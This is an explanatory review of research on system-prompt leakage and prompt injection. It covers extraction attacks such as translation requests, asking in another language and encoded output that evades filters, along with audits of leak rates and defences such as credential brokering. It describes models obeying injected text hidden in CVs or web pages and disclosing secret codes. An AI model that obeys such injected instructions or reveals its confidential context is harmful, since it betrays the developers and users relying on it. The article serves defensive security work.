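# Do keeping secrets out of system prompts and fine-tuning for narrow tasks reduce leakage and off-task behaviour in language models?

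## System prompts, fine-tuning and the two recommendations

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text. Most companies that want an assistant for a bank or a travel site adapt a general model rather than train one from scratch. They usually write instructions that are placed before every conversation, and sometimes also train the model further on examples of the job.

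For security, developers who write instructions for a model are advised to keep passwords, keys and private data out of them. Developers who can train the model are advised to specialise it, in the hope that a model with one job will be harder to divert from that job. The two recommendations act on different things, and developers can easily assume that either gives protection it does not.

### The parts of a deployed assistant

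The system prompt is text from the developer that precedes the user's messages and that the user normally does not see. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gives the example of a line telling the model that it is a helpful financial assistant with a concise manner. Prompts in real products also hold policies and directions for using tools, and some hold API keys, the strings by which a program identifies itself to an outside service. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compare the system prompt to the program logic of ordinary software, and the model to the engine that executes it. The comparison reflects the prompt's importance but overstates its force, because a processor carries out the instructions it receives, whereas a model only becomes more likely to produce text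 that fits them.

Most assistants now take in more than a prompt and a question. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. With tools, the model writes a request, such as a search or a database query, and the application runs it and adds the result to the input. An agent is a model that does this in a loop. The context is all the text the model reads before it answers: the system prompt, the conversation, retrieved documents, tool results, and any memory saved from earlier sessions.

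For example, when a customer asks a travel planner how to get from a hotel to a museum, the application gives the model the system prompt, then the earlier conversation, then the question. The model writes a request for a route, and the program calls a mapping service and adds the reply to the model's input. When the model composes its answer, the developer's rules, the customer's words and a third party's data are all in one sequence of tokens.

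Markers in the string label each stretch as system text, user text or tool output, and these labels are supposed to convey rank. Under a trained rule called the instruction hierarchy, system instructions outrank user instructions, which outrank text from tools and documents. But *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes role labels as conventions with no separation in the architecture behind them. The same network processes every token, and a model follows the ranking only as far as it has learned to in training. That learning is imperfect. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models infer who is speaking from how a passage sounds, even when its label indicates a different source.

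Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes a model follow someone else's instruction instead of the developer's. The injection is direct if the user types the text, and indirect if it arrives in a document or a tool result. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model follows that line as an instruction even though the recruiter meant the whole CV as data.

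NIST compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form field and the database runs them. In both cases, data and instructions travel through one channel. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection has a cure. A parameterised query fixes the command in advance and passes the user's text purely as a value, so the database can never execute it. A language model has no equivalent place for a value, since it uses every part of its input only to predict the next token. David C therefore concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. The two accounts agree on the flaw but differ on whether the comparison helps developers or leaves them waiting for a fix that may not come.

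### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. The developer collects pairs, each an input with the output the model ought to give: a customer's question and a good reply, say, or a contract and its summary. Training then adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its predictions, so that the desired outputs become likelier. Write x for an input, y for the desired output and θ for the weights. Supervised fine-tuning looks for weights that make

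L(θ) = − Σ log p(y | x; θ)

as small as possible, where the sum runs over all the pairs and p(y | x; θ) is the probability the model gives to the desired output. The loss L falls as those probabilities rise.

In the same notation, a model with a system prompt s answers according to p(y | s, x; θ). A developer who edits the prompt changes s but not θ, so the edit has an effect only while the text stays in the context. A developer who fine-tunes changes θ, and the model uses the new weights for every later answer, including answers to inputs that look nothing like the training pairs. Nobody can read through the weights and delete one learned behaviour the way they could delete a sentence from a prompt. Fine-tuned models commonly run with a system prompt as well.

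Prompt tuning is a hybrid of prompting and fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues explain that it trains a short series of numerical vectors placed before the input and leaves the model's weights fixed. These "soft prompts" steer the model as written instructions do, but they need not correspond to any words.

Narrow fine-tuning is fine-tuning on examples of one task or a small set of tasks. The model has usually already had a good deal of training. NIST describes a typical pipeline as pre-training on vast amounts of internet text, followed by supervised fine-tuning on a much smaller set of ideal answers, and then reinforcement learning, in which people's preferences between answers supply the reward. Anything the model has learned about refusing requests or ranking instructions comes from this earlier training, and narrow fine-tuning builds on it. The loss formula has terms only for the pairs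 in the data set. If every pair shows the assigned task done well, no term directly penalises the model for doing another task when a user asks. Making a model accept its assigned tasks and refuse all others, called scoping, is a separate aim that plain examples of the task do not express.

Not every developer can fine-tune. Yang and colleagues point out that a platform hosting many applications generally runs them on shared models, which may also serve its public interface and its business customers. Changing the weights for one application could degrade the others, and tuning for each application would add prohibitive overhead. Developers on such a platform can keep secrets out of their system prompts immediately, but to fine-tune for a narrow task they need their own model or a provider that sells fine-tuning as a service.

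### Where the recommendations come from

The advice to keep secrets out of system prompts comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, an open community that publishes ranked lists of software risks. Its 2025 list for language-model applications gave system prompts their own entry. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* states that the system prompt is not a secret and that developers should not use it as a security control, so the prompt should not contain credentials or connection strings.

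OWASP's reasoning covers more than passwords, because it sees the real risk in what a system prompt contains or is asked to do, rather than in the prompt's disclosure. One of its examples is a banking chatbot whose prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. A customer who reads the figure has only learned a fact about the bank if the bank's own servers enforce the limit. But if nothing except the prompt enforces it, the bank is relying on a language model to control access, and is exposed even if nobody ever sees the prompt. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of a prompt's restrictions anyway by using the application and watching how it responds.

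In the entry, OWASP recommends four measures. Developers should move sensitive data to systems that the model does not directly access. OWASP counts database names, user roles and permission structures as sensitive, as well as keys. Developers should avoid relying on the prompt for strict control of behaviour. They should place guardrails outside the model, preferably an independent check on its output. They should also enforce authorisation and privilege separation in deterministic, auditable code. Where an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends several agents, each with the least privilege its task requires. OWASP says training a model not to reveal its prompt can be effective but is "not a guarantee".

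OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list on 3 August and renamed the entry "Hidden Context Exposure". According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, the entry extends to developer instructions, policy information and tool schemas, which tell a model what each tool does and how to call it. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover all of this, to keep credentials and tokens out of it, and not to use it as the sole control over who may do what. The new name is sensible, because a key in a tool description is as much a part of the context as a key in the system prompt.

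The rankings deserve less weight than the advice because they still mostly reflect expert opinion. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that practitioners' votes made up 75% of the score and data from 6,639 recorded incidents the other 25%. The project leads' general advice was to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to arrange the system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled.

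The advice to fine-tune for narrow tasks is harder to trace to an authority. NIST lists "fine-tuning task-specific models" among the training techniques that researchers have developed against indirect prompt injection, alongside training models to respect a hierarchy of trust. It gives no figure for how much either helps. It warns that current mitigations do not fully protect against every attack technique, and suggests that designers may assume injection is possible wherever a model processes untrusted input. The rationale for task-specific fine-tuning is presumably that a model trained only to summarise documents, for example, is unlikely to follow instructions inside them.

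So NIST offers task-specific training here as a way to resist injected instructions, not to keep a prompt confidential or make an assistant decline off-topic questions. Elsewhere, it describes fine-tuning for a particular use simply as one way developers customise a general model. The popular version of the advice, that a specialised model stays on task and leaks less, goes well beyond what NIST says.

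### Four questions

Much of the confusion comes from treating different failures as the same. The travel planner can fail in four ways, and testing for one of them reveals little about the others.

Prompt extraction means getting a model to reveal its system prompt, word for word or in substance. It counts as a leak whether the prompt contains a credential or only routine instructions, such as to be polite.

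A leaked system prompt can cause harm, but the leak rate does not measure how often it does. Yang and colleagues found that more than 80% of the applications they tested leaked their prompts, and only 1.6% of those that leaked exposed access secrets such as keys. In one popular travel-planning application, the system prompt contained a key for the mapping service Amap, which enabled route-planning calls. Anyone who extracted that prompt could run up usage on the developer's account.

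A model behaves off-task when it serves out-of-scope requests. For example, a customer may ask the planner for help with chemistry homework and get it. No confidential information leaks and the customer deceives nobody, but the developer pays for the tokens and may be embarrassed by the answer.

A model that refuses every off-task request, such as chemistry homework, can still obey injected instructions. Suppose a hotel's web page contains hidden text telling the planner to recommend that hotel. If the planner complies, its answer is still travel advice, which is within its task. Similarly, in the CV case, the model is still scoring CVs even though a candidate dictates the score.

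The questions overlap, which is partly why people merge them. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues treat extraction as one possible outcome of prompt injection, the other being "goal hijacking", where the model performs a different task. They count an injection as successful if the model completes a user's task in place of its original one, even if the user's task is harmless. In their example, a model that should summarise a book writes a recipe for red-berry cheesecake instead. Many harmless off-topic requests therefore count as successful injections. This definition is workable for studying whether models keep to their instructions, but a developer deciding what to fix needs to distinguish a cheesecake recipe from a stolen customer file. "Injection" here therefore refers only to cases where someone's text displaces the developer's instruction.

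### Expected harm

A simple product helps in weighing the first recommendation. For any piece of information in the context,

expected harm = p × h,

where p is the chance that someone not entitled to the information obtains it, and h is the harm that its disclosure would do. David C's advice on injection has the same structure: since developers cannot remove the risk, they should reduce the likelihood of an attack or its impact.

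Instructions to keep the prompt confidential, training against extraction and output filters all aim to reduce p, the probability that the prompt leaks, while taking a secret out of the prompt reduces h, the harm a leak would do. The planner's prompt may leak as readily as before, but the leaked text no longer contains the key, so the harm from exposing that key by this route is zero whatever the value of p.

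It is also hard to keep p small when an attacker can keep trying. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who can send unlimited queries and try again after each refusal. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 1%, five hundred attempts bring it above 99%. Real attempts are not independent, and a provider may notice and block someone who makes five hundred of them. Still, a defence that stops 99% of attempts is a poor way to protect a password, because a single leak exposes it.

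Sources disagree about the value of h once passwords are removed from the prompt. OWASP's position implies that it should be low in a well-built system. Yang and colleagues regard the prompt itself as a critical asset, because every leaked prompt in their sample contained task specifications and operating rules that a competitor could use to rebuild the application. NIST also accepts that prompts can be commercial secrets. A bank whose chatbot has an ordinary prompt and well-guarded servers loses very little from a leak. A small company whose product is largely a carefully written prompt could lose a great deal, and it cannot withhold that text from the model, because the model needs it to do the job.

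## How system prompts leak, and how often

A model that can use its system prompt can also repeat it. To follow a prompt, the model has to use information from it in the answer, and the simplest way to do that is to copy. An assistant copies when it quotes a refund policy to a customer, or puts a city from the first message into a search request. Nothing in the architecture prevents the answer y in p(y | s, x; θ) from being the system prompt s itself. If a user asks for the text above, the model is likely to output s unless training or another instruction makes a refusal more likely.

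In *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this copying inside the network. They compared three cases in which a model reproduced its prompt exactly with three in which it reproduced none of it. They examined the model's attention heads, components that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. In the exact copies, a few heads linked each new token to the token just before it in the original prompt. When the model reproduced none of the prompt, those links were close to zero outside the first two layers. The pattern is consistent with copying, but six cases are too few to settle the mechanism.

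Their larger experiments, which bear more directly on secrets, found that bigger models leaked more within a family that differed only in size. Prompts with predictable wording leaked more than odd ones. Long prompts seldom leaked in full, but with prompts of about 660 tokens, attacks on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model almost always recovered at least twelve consecutive tokens. Attacks could still extract exact copies of some tool descriptions in JSON, a structured data format, at lengths where ordinary prose almost never leaked in full. Those descriptions contain web addresses and generated keys, so a developer cannot count on a key being too strange for the model to reproduce.

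### Why an instruction to keep quiet can fail

Developers who want to keep a prompt private usually add a line telling the model not to disclose it. The line makes disclosure less likely, but the model's next token also depends on the user's request, which makes disclosure more likely.

Yang and colleagues studied this competition in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Their account rests on how attention works. When a model computes a token, each attention head forms a query vector q for the current position and a key vector kᵢ for every earlier token. It scores how well they match and turns the scores into weights:

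ℓᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d  and  aᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ),

where d is the length of the vectors. The second step, called softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. A token with a large weight contributes more to what the model writes next.

The team combined 10 system prompts, 100 defensive instructions and 200 attack queries in every possible way, which gave 200,000 tests per model. For each test they computed

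defence attention ratio = A_def / (A_def + A_adv),

where A_def is the average attention that the output pays to a token of the defensive instruction, and A_adv is the average for a token of the attacker's query. A ratio of one half means equal attention. In successful extractions the ratio was lower than in failed ones, and the difference was already present at the first token of the answer. Yang and colleagues call this shift away from the defensive instruction "attention drift".

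They then traced where the difference arises. The network's internal representations of the two texts showed almost no imbalance, and the key vectors showed a slight one. A clear gap first appeared in the scores ℓᵢ. They suggest this is because the query vector reflects the reply the model is about to write, which resembles the latest request more than a standing rule. Softmax then widened the gap because it exponentiates the scores. Most scores are negative and contribute little, so the outcome depends on a small group of positive ones. On Llama-2-7B, about 1.5% of the attacker's tokens and 1.4% of the defensive tokens had non-negative scores, which averaged 0.335 and 0.242 respectively.

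The paper derives an approximation for the result:

attention on attack / attention on defence ≈ (n_A ρ_A / n_D ρ_D) × exp(μ_A − μ_D).

Here n is the number of tokens in each text, ρ is the share of them with non-negative scores, and μ is the average of those scores. For texts of equal length, the published averages give a ratio of about 1.2 on the two Llama models and 1.6 on Mistral, which favours the attacker's text. This imbalance is much smaller than in the paper's illustration of a successful attack, where the defence is almost entirely neglected. The true gap may well be wider than these ratios suggest, because averages hide unusually high scores, to which the exponential gives most weight. Still, these figures do not establish that such a small difference in scores is enough to defeat a defence.

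Attention drift is better established as a marker of successful extraction than as its root cause. Low attention to the defensive instruction might produce the leak, or it might merely accompany a leak caused by other processes in the network. The best evidence comes from the team's own defence, AREA, which adds a short learned sequence of vectors after the defensive instruction. One part of the training raises attention to the instruction, and another trains the model to give a set refusal when attacked. Protection weakened when the team removed the attention part, so attention plays some role, but it weakened slightly more when they removed the refusal part.

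### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues recount that in early 2023 a user got Microsoft's Bing Chat to print its confidential rules, including its internal codename, Sydney. Microsoft confirmed that the text was genuine, but attackers rarely get such confirmation. A model can make up a plausible system prompt, so anyone who counts leaks needs a way to check whether the text is real.

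In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) tested extraction on prompts they already knew. They attacked 11 models with five handwritten queries and a hundred paraphrases of them, but used only 15 of the most effective queries on GPT-4 to limit the cost. They counted an extraction as successful if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. The average success rate ranged from 68% on Alpaca-7B, a small early model, to 95% on Llama-2-chat-70B, and was 86% on GPT-4. None of the prompts included an instruction to keep them private.

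The team checked whether an extraction was genuine, without knowing the real prompt, by comparing it with other attempts on the same prompt. Attempts that copy the real text tend to resemble each other more than invented ones do. They trained a small classifier on 16,000 extraction attempts to use these comparisons to estimate how much of the real text each attempt contained. Its confident estimates were right more than 90% of the time on most of the models they plotted and about 80% of the time on Alpaca.

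Zhang and colleagues also attacked live products. Bing Chat had instructions to refuse to discuss its prompt, but they obtained what appeared to be the whole prompt by asking in Japanese. The prompt they extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet closely matched a published version, except that it lacked three sentences and had one new one. The same differences appeared in every language they used, so they suspected that Anthropic had edited the prompt in the meantime.

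### Leaks from deployed applications

Yang and colleagues made the broadest count across commercial platforms. They picked 200 applications from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent platforms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They took attack queries from public security collections and sent each one ten times. Where they could reach a developer, they asked whether the output was the real prompt. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if the suspected text recurred with consistent meaning in at least seven of the ten replies and two researchers agreed after reading the logs separately.

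By that standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked, or 89%. Rates on individual platforms, which the paper anonymises, ranged from 81% to 93.5%. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite a similar figure from Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025), who found that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs were vulnerable to extraction.

About 52% of the leaking applications, some 550, had an instruction against disclosure in their prompts. That figure alone does not show how little such instructions help, because nobody knows how many of the 136 applications that did not leak also had one. But even if all 136 did, about 80% of the applications with the instruction still leaked.

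Some of the leaked prompts held more than task logic:

| Content of the leaked prompts | Share |
|---|---|
| Task specifications and operating rules | 100% |
| Workflow details, such as tool names and parameters | 5.1% |
| Content from private documents | 4.7% |
| Developers' personal data, including home addresses | 2.9% |
| Access secrets, such as API keys and private endpoints | 1.6% |
| Internal rules for defending the underlying model | 0.8% |

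The 1.6% is about 17 applications. That is few, but they were popular public products whose developers had good reason to be careful. The team wrote to 368 developers. Many replied that they had thought users could not see the prompt, and some then revoked keys or deleted personal details.

Like any test based on agreement, the seven-in-ten rule can mistake consistent guesses for leaks. An application called "Travel Planner" can describe a travel planner's instructions consistently without quoting them. Keys and home addresses are much harder to invent by accident, so the evidence for those leaks is stronger than for vaguer ones.

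In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that chooses among 28 hand-designed extraction strategies and learns which ones work on each target. They report success on all 41 commercial models they tried, 85% of them at the first attempt. An extraction needed a consistency score of at least 0.7 to count as a success. The score is the average of the similarity between repeated attempts with one strategy and the similarity between attempts with different strategies.

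The team checked the method against known texts. The Grok prompt it recovered scored 0.89 for similarity with the one xAI had published. The instructions it recovered for a component of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 0.94 against a version others had obtained by decompiling the software. In conversations where the researchers knew the true prompt, consistency and accuracy correlated at 0.94.

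The headline figure of 100% nevertheless overstates the result. Only one of the 41 extractions, Grok's, was verbatim. Zheng and colleagues class 29% as strong reconstructions with specific rules, and 68% as weak ones that contain little beyond the model's identity and general commitments to be helpful and harmless. A model can produce that kind of description from its training, with no hidden prompt to copy, and will do so consistently. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to training on other companies' outputs. They acknowledge that for most targets the score measures agreement, not accuracy. The study is good evidence that an automated agent can recover some real prompts, but it provides little evidence of how many of the 41 it recovered.

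### The Nevan audit

In an audit named Nevan, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues put a random 16-character code, which no model could guess, in the system prompt and ordered the model never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to obtain the code, and only an exact match counted. The software hid the code from the agent so that the agent could not carry it from one conversation to another.

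The agent targeted the 363 models in OpenRouter's catalogue on 6 October 2026 that accepted and produced text. OpenRouter is a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. The agent obtained the code from 296 models (82%) and failed with 50. The other 17 could not be tested, for instance because they handled only audio. Excluding those 17, the agent succeeded with 86% of the models.

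Most captures took little effort. Ready-made techniques accounted for 234 of them, nearly all in a single message. The first technique, a request for a translation into French, captured 116 models, although the system prompt expressly forbade disclosure through translation. French ranked first because it was tested first. Captured models left the queue, so later languages were tried only on models that had resisted the earlier attempts.

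The list of models that held out is more encouraging. It includes:

- Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Sonnet 5.5
- GPT-5.5 and the tested models of the GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 series
- Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash
- Grok 4.6 and 4.7

Slightly older related models leaked the code, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.5. Zhang and colleagues had found a weak tendency for more capable models to leak more. The newest models appear to have reversed it, probably because of training on the instruction hierarchy. Release date does not fully explain the results, since GPT-5 did not leak the code but the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did. Half of the 50 successes are OpenAI models, many of them variants of one another, so the 50 results are not independent.

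Zoppi Serpa and colleagues say only that their attempts on the models that held out failed, but those attempts were not trivial. In the last stage, the researcher and the agent held about 2,700 conversations, most of them with the remaining models, and obtained one more code. An attacker with a small budget would probably fail against these models today. A better technique could suddenly change that, and a developer who has stored a password in the prompt would have no warning.

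A capture proves only that the model put a user's request above an explicit system instruction at least once. The team did not repeat successful attempts, so the audit gives no value for q, the chance of success per attempt. A model that leaks every time and one that leaks once in a hundred attempts can both appear as captured.

The code was also meaningless, and the prompt did not describe it as a password or a patient's record, which a model might guard more carefully. Nobody has rerun the audit with realistic secrets. The survey by Yang and colleagues partly fills this gap because it found real keys in leaked prompts, but it cannot show how many other applications held a key without leaking it.

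Several of the captured models seem, from their names, to serve a single purpose, so their results bear on the advice to specialise. The audit does not describe what each model is for. All three sizes of Tencent's Hy-MT2, presumably translation models, disclosed the code, as did two versions of Schematron, whose name suggests a tool for extracting structured data. Two of the three Hy-MT2 models disclosed it when asked for a translation. That request matched the models' apparent purpose, and a model trained to translate whatever it receives is unlikely to refuse it.

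These captures show that specialisation does not by itself stop a model from repeating its context. The audit did not compare attacks on the same model before and after specialised training, so it does not show whether that training makes leaks more or less likely.

### Defences that try to hide the prompt

Tests of the simplest defence, an instruction to refuse, appear to contradict each other. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, tried three fixed attack queries on five models. On GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, the attacks succeeded between 29% and 99% of the time without a defence, and 0% of the time with a defensive instruction. On Gemma-2, a small open model, they still succeeded between 65% and 75% of the time with the instruction. Zheng and colleagues tested their adaptive agent on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok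 4.1 Fast, and found that a plain instruction lowered the average similarity between extracted and real prompts by only 6%, from 0.72 to 0.68. On Claude, similarity rose slightly. A long instruction describing known attack types lowered the average by 18%.

The results conflict partly because the studies measured leakage differently. Das and colleagues counted a success only when similarity reached 0.9, so a fair paraphrase of the prompt counted as a failed attack, while Zheng and colleagues gave credit for partial recovery. Similarity scores from different software are not strictly comparable, but an average of 0.72 without any defence would not have counted as a leak under the 0.9 threshold. The attacks also differed in whether they could respond to a refusal, which a fixed query cannot do. In Das and colleagues' results, the success rate under the defensive instruction is identical for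 all three attacks on every model and data set, which separate tests would be very unlikely to produce. A defensive instruction probably stops many casual attempts to copy a strong model's prompt word for word, but does much less against someone who persists and will accept the substance.

Yang and colleagues compared seven published defences on a benchmark of 50 realistic prompts, with 200 attack queries per model and about 5,000 ordinary questions. GPT-4.1 scored how much information leaked and how useful the ordinary answers were, each from 1 to 10. The table gives the results on Llama-3.1-8B, with a plain instruction and AREA for comparison.

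| Defence | How it works | Leakage (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | Tells the model not to disclose the prompt | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| Random insertion | Scatters irrelevant tokens around the prompt | 6.02 | 7.13 |
| Repeated prefix | Puts a long meaningless sequence first | 5.63 | 7.42 |
| Fake prompt | Offers a decoy for attackers to extract | 6.20 | 7.21 |
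| Only local lookup | Limits how much text the model may quote | 7.09 | 7.59 |
| PromptKeeper | Tests each answer and replaces suspect ones | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| PromptObfuscation | Replaces the prompt with learned vectors | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec | Injects the prompt's effect into the network's middle layers | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA | Adds learned vectors after the instruction | 1.40 | 7.13 |

The four defences that alter the prompt's wording come from Liang and colleagues, who reported that extraction fell by up to 71% in their own tests. Against the newer attacks, these defences did no better than a plain instruction, to within half a point.

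Another defence is to filter the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that blocked any answer sharing five consecutive words with the prompt, and it completely stopped their original attack on three models, including GPT-4. They then asked for the prompt in a disguised form that they could decode afterwards. The filter still protected Alpaca-7B, which was too weak to follow the request, but they recovered between 68% and 80% of prompts from Llama-2-chat-70B. This attack relies on following unusual formatting requests, an ability that also makes models useful.

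*PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) tests for leakage without relying on matching words. It measures how probable the answer is under the model, on average per token, given the system prompt, and compares that figure with two distributions prepared in advance, one from answers written with the prompt and one from answers written without it. If the answer appears to depend too much on the prompt, PromptKeeper discards it and generates another from a harmless dummy prompt.

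The difficulty is that a good answer should depend on the prompt. Jiang and colleagues note that only a prompt the model never receives is perfectly private, and such a prompt has no effect. Even answers to ordinary questions, such as what the assistant can help with, reveal some of its instructions. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, useful answers varied so widely that the test flagged many of them. With PromptKeeper, the other two models leaked far less, at about 2.5, but usefulness fell to between 4 and 4.5.

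Jiang and colleagues replace suspect answers because a refusal would itself reveal information. An attacker could guess at part of the prompt, ask the model to repeat the guess, and learn from a refusal that it was close. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues later observed this when they asked Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, one of the models that had not revealed its secret code, to repeat lists of random strings. It complied 20 times out of 20 when the list was unrelated to the code, but refused 8 times out of 20 when the list included three characters from it. In the same situation, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused 10 times out of 20 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never refused. No one has used these refusals to extract a full secret, but they can reveal parts of one even if the model never prints it.

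PromptObfuscation and SysVec replace the readable prompt with numerical vectors trained to have the same effect. They leaked the least in the benchmark but also reduced usefulness the most, because the training examples do not cover everything a detailed prompt governs. In a trial with three working agents, PromptObfuscation preserved a simple persona but lost many of the rules in a long prompt. Neither method looks suitable for credentials, because a key that the model has to write into a request must remain recoverable from the vectors.

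AREA keeps the written prompt and adds eight learned vectors after the defensive instruction, which is why it preserves more usefulness. Training takes about nine minutes on one high-end processor and must be repeated for each new prompt. The team that designed AREA also designed the benchmark and the combined score on which it wins, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. The team also tested AREA against attackers who adapt. When these attackers could select their best attempts by comparing them with the true prompt, which real attackers can't do, AREA leaked most of the prompt's meaning within 90 rounds, mainly as paraphrase.

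Another defence is to detect extraction attempts in users' messages. Detectors built for prompt injection do not work well for this. One that Yang and colleagues tried caught only 38.3% of extraction queries, since many of them sound like innocent requests and do not try to change the model's task. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a system that examines the whole series of a user's messages. It checks each message alone, then links messages with similar meanings into a graph. A neural network then classifies the pattern as repeated probing or a customer rephrasing a question.

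In traffic that mixed attacks with ordinary queries, AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary queries. With this defence in place, two automated attackers that learn from each reply recovered an exact prompt in at most 1% of attempts, and recovered it inside a longer answer in at most 9%. Those are strong results for a defence that needs no access to the model. The tests cover only attackers who stay within one session, not those who spread their questions over several accounts, and they exclude requests that arrive through a document or a tool. Nayan and colleagues say that a lower measured leak rate does not prove that a prompt will stay secret.

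## What taking secrets out of the prompt changes

Deleting a key from the prompt protects it more reliably than any defence against extraction, because a model cannot repeat a key from its context if the key isn't there.

A model gives an answer y with probability p(y | c; θ), where c is everything in the context and θ is the model's weights. A secret k can affect this probability only through c or θ. If k is statistically independent of both, the model gives the same answers with the same probabilities whatever k is, and an attacker can do no better than guess. For a random code of 16 letters and digits, like the one in the Nevan audit, each guess has about a 1 in 5 × 10²⁸ chance of being right. Better attack techniques do not change those odds, so the argument holds for future models as well as current ones.

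Independence is the difficult requirement. The value must not appear elsewhere in the context, the model must not have memorised it in training, and nobody must be able to infer it from what remains. A random key easily meets the last of these conditions, but a password made from the company's name and the year does not, nor does a secret discount limit that customers can find by haggling with the assistant.

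The first condition can fail without the developer noticing. Zhang (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills, add-ons that an agent loads for particular jobs. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities, because agent frameworks feed whatever a program prints into the model's context. A forgotten print statement can therefore put a key back into the context after the developer has deleted it from the prompt.

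At the rates Yang and colleagues found in their survey of 1,200 applications, about 887 of every 1,000 applications leak their prompts, and about 14 of those 887 expose an access secret. If every developer moved the secrets elsewhere and the three conditions held, the 14 would fall to zero, but about 887 applications would still leak their prompts. The figure of 14 slightly overcounts stolen keys, because the category also includes private web addresses and system identifiers.

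Removing secrets also protects applications that have not leaked yet. If the other 113 hold secrets at the same rate, which nobody has checked, a better attack could extract secrets from about two more. Developers can also remove some of the other leaked material. About 26 of the 887 reveal a developer's personal details, such as a home address, which an assistant rarely needs. About 42 reveal content from private documents, which is harder to remove if the assistant has to answer questions about them.

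Deleting a key from the prompt doesn't stop anyone who has already extracted it from using it. The travel planner's developer had to invalidate the Amap key after Yang and colleagues reported the leak.

### Using a key the model never sees

The planner still has to call the mapping service, so the key must be stored somewhere. Many agent frameworks direct developers to unencrypted environment variables, which any program running in the same environment can read, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). That is good enough for a chatbot that only produces text, but an agent that runs commands can read its own environment, which puts the key back in the context. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes this weakness in the company's own earlier design, which ran code written by its model Claude in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection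 only had to get Claude to read its environment.

The alternative is credential brokering, in which software outside the model holds the key and makes the authenticated call. For the travel planner it would work like this:

1. The developer stores the Amap key in a vault, together with the address of the mapping service and the place in a request where the key belongs.
2. The model's context lists a connection called "maps" and what it can do.
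3. When a customer asks for a route, the model writes a request that names the connection and gives the two places.
4. The broker checks that the request is going to the mapping service's address, adds the key and sends it.
5. The broker passes the route back to the model without the key.

An attacker who extracts the entire context finds the name of a connection but not its credential. Docker's documentation page *Credentials* describes a sandbox whose environment variable holds a dummy value, because some software refuses to start if the variable is empty. A proxy outside the sandbox writes the real credential into the outgoing request. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents deployed in healthcare, puts the proxy in a separate container beside each agent. An attacker who takes over such an agent can still send requests through the proxy, so the proxy also limits their rate,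 size and destinations. Otherwise, an attacker could run up the planner's mapping bill without learning the key.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker of this kind sold by the company they work for. On 27 September 2026 they ran code inside the product's sandbox and looked for credentials where an intruder would look, including environment variables, 12 common file locations and the headers of outgoing requests. They also called three outside services that echo back whatever they receive, to see whether the broker would attach the credential to a request for the wrong address. All 16 probes gave the result the team had specified in advance. A call to GitHub succeeded even though the calling code held no credential, so the results can't be explained by the sandbox lacking a working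 connection.

The "16 out of 16" result comes from a narrow test. It used two connections, and the second, to an economic data service, did not work because the broker put the key in a header instead of the web address, where the service expected it. Nothing leaked, but the experiment never showed that connection authenticating. The probes were scripted checks, and no hijacked model tried to get the key. Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects, and they say the most valuable next step would be to run an established prompt-injection benchmark against the system.

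They also rated eight threats before and after brokering. They used their own judgement to score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, then multiplied the two.
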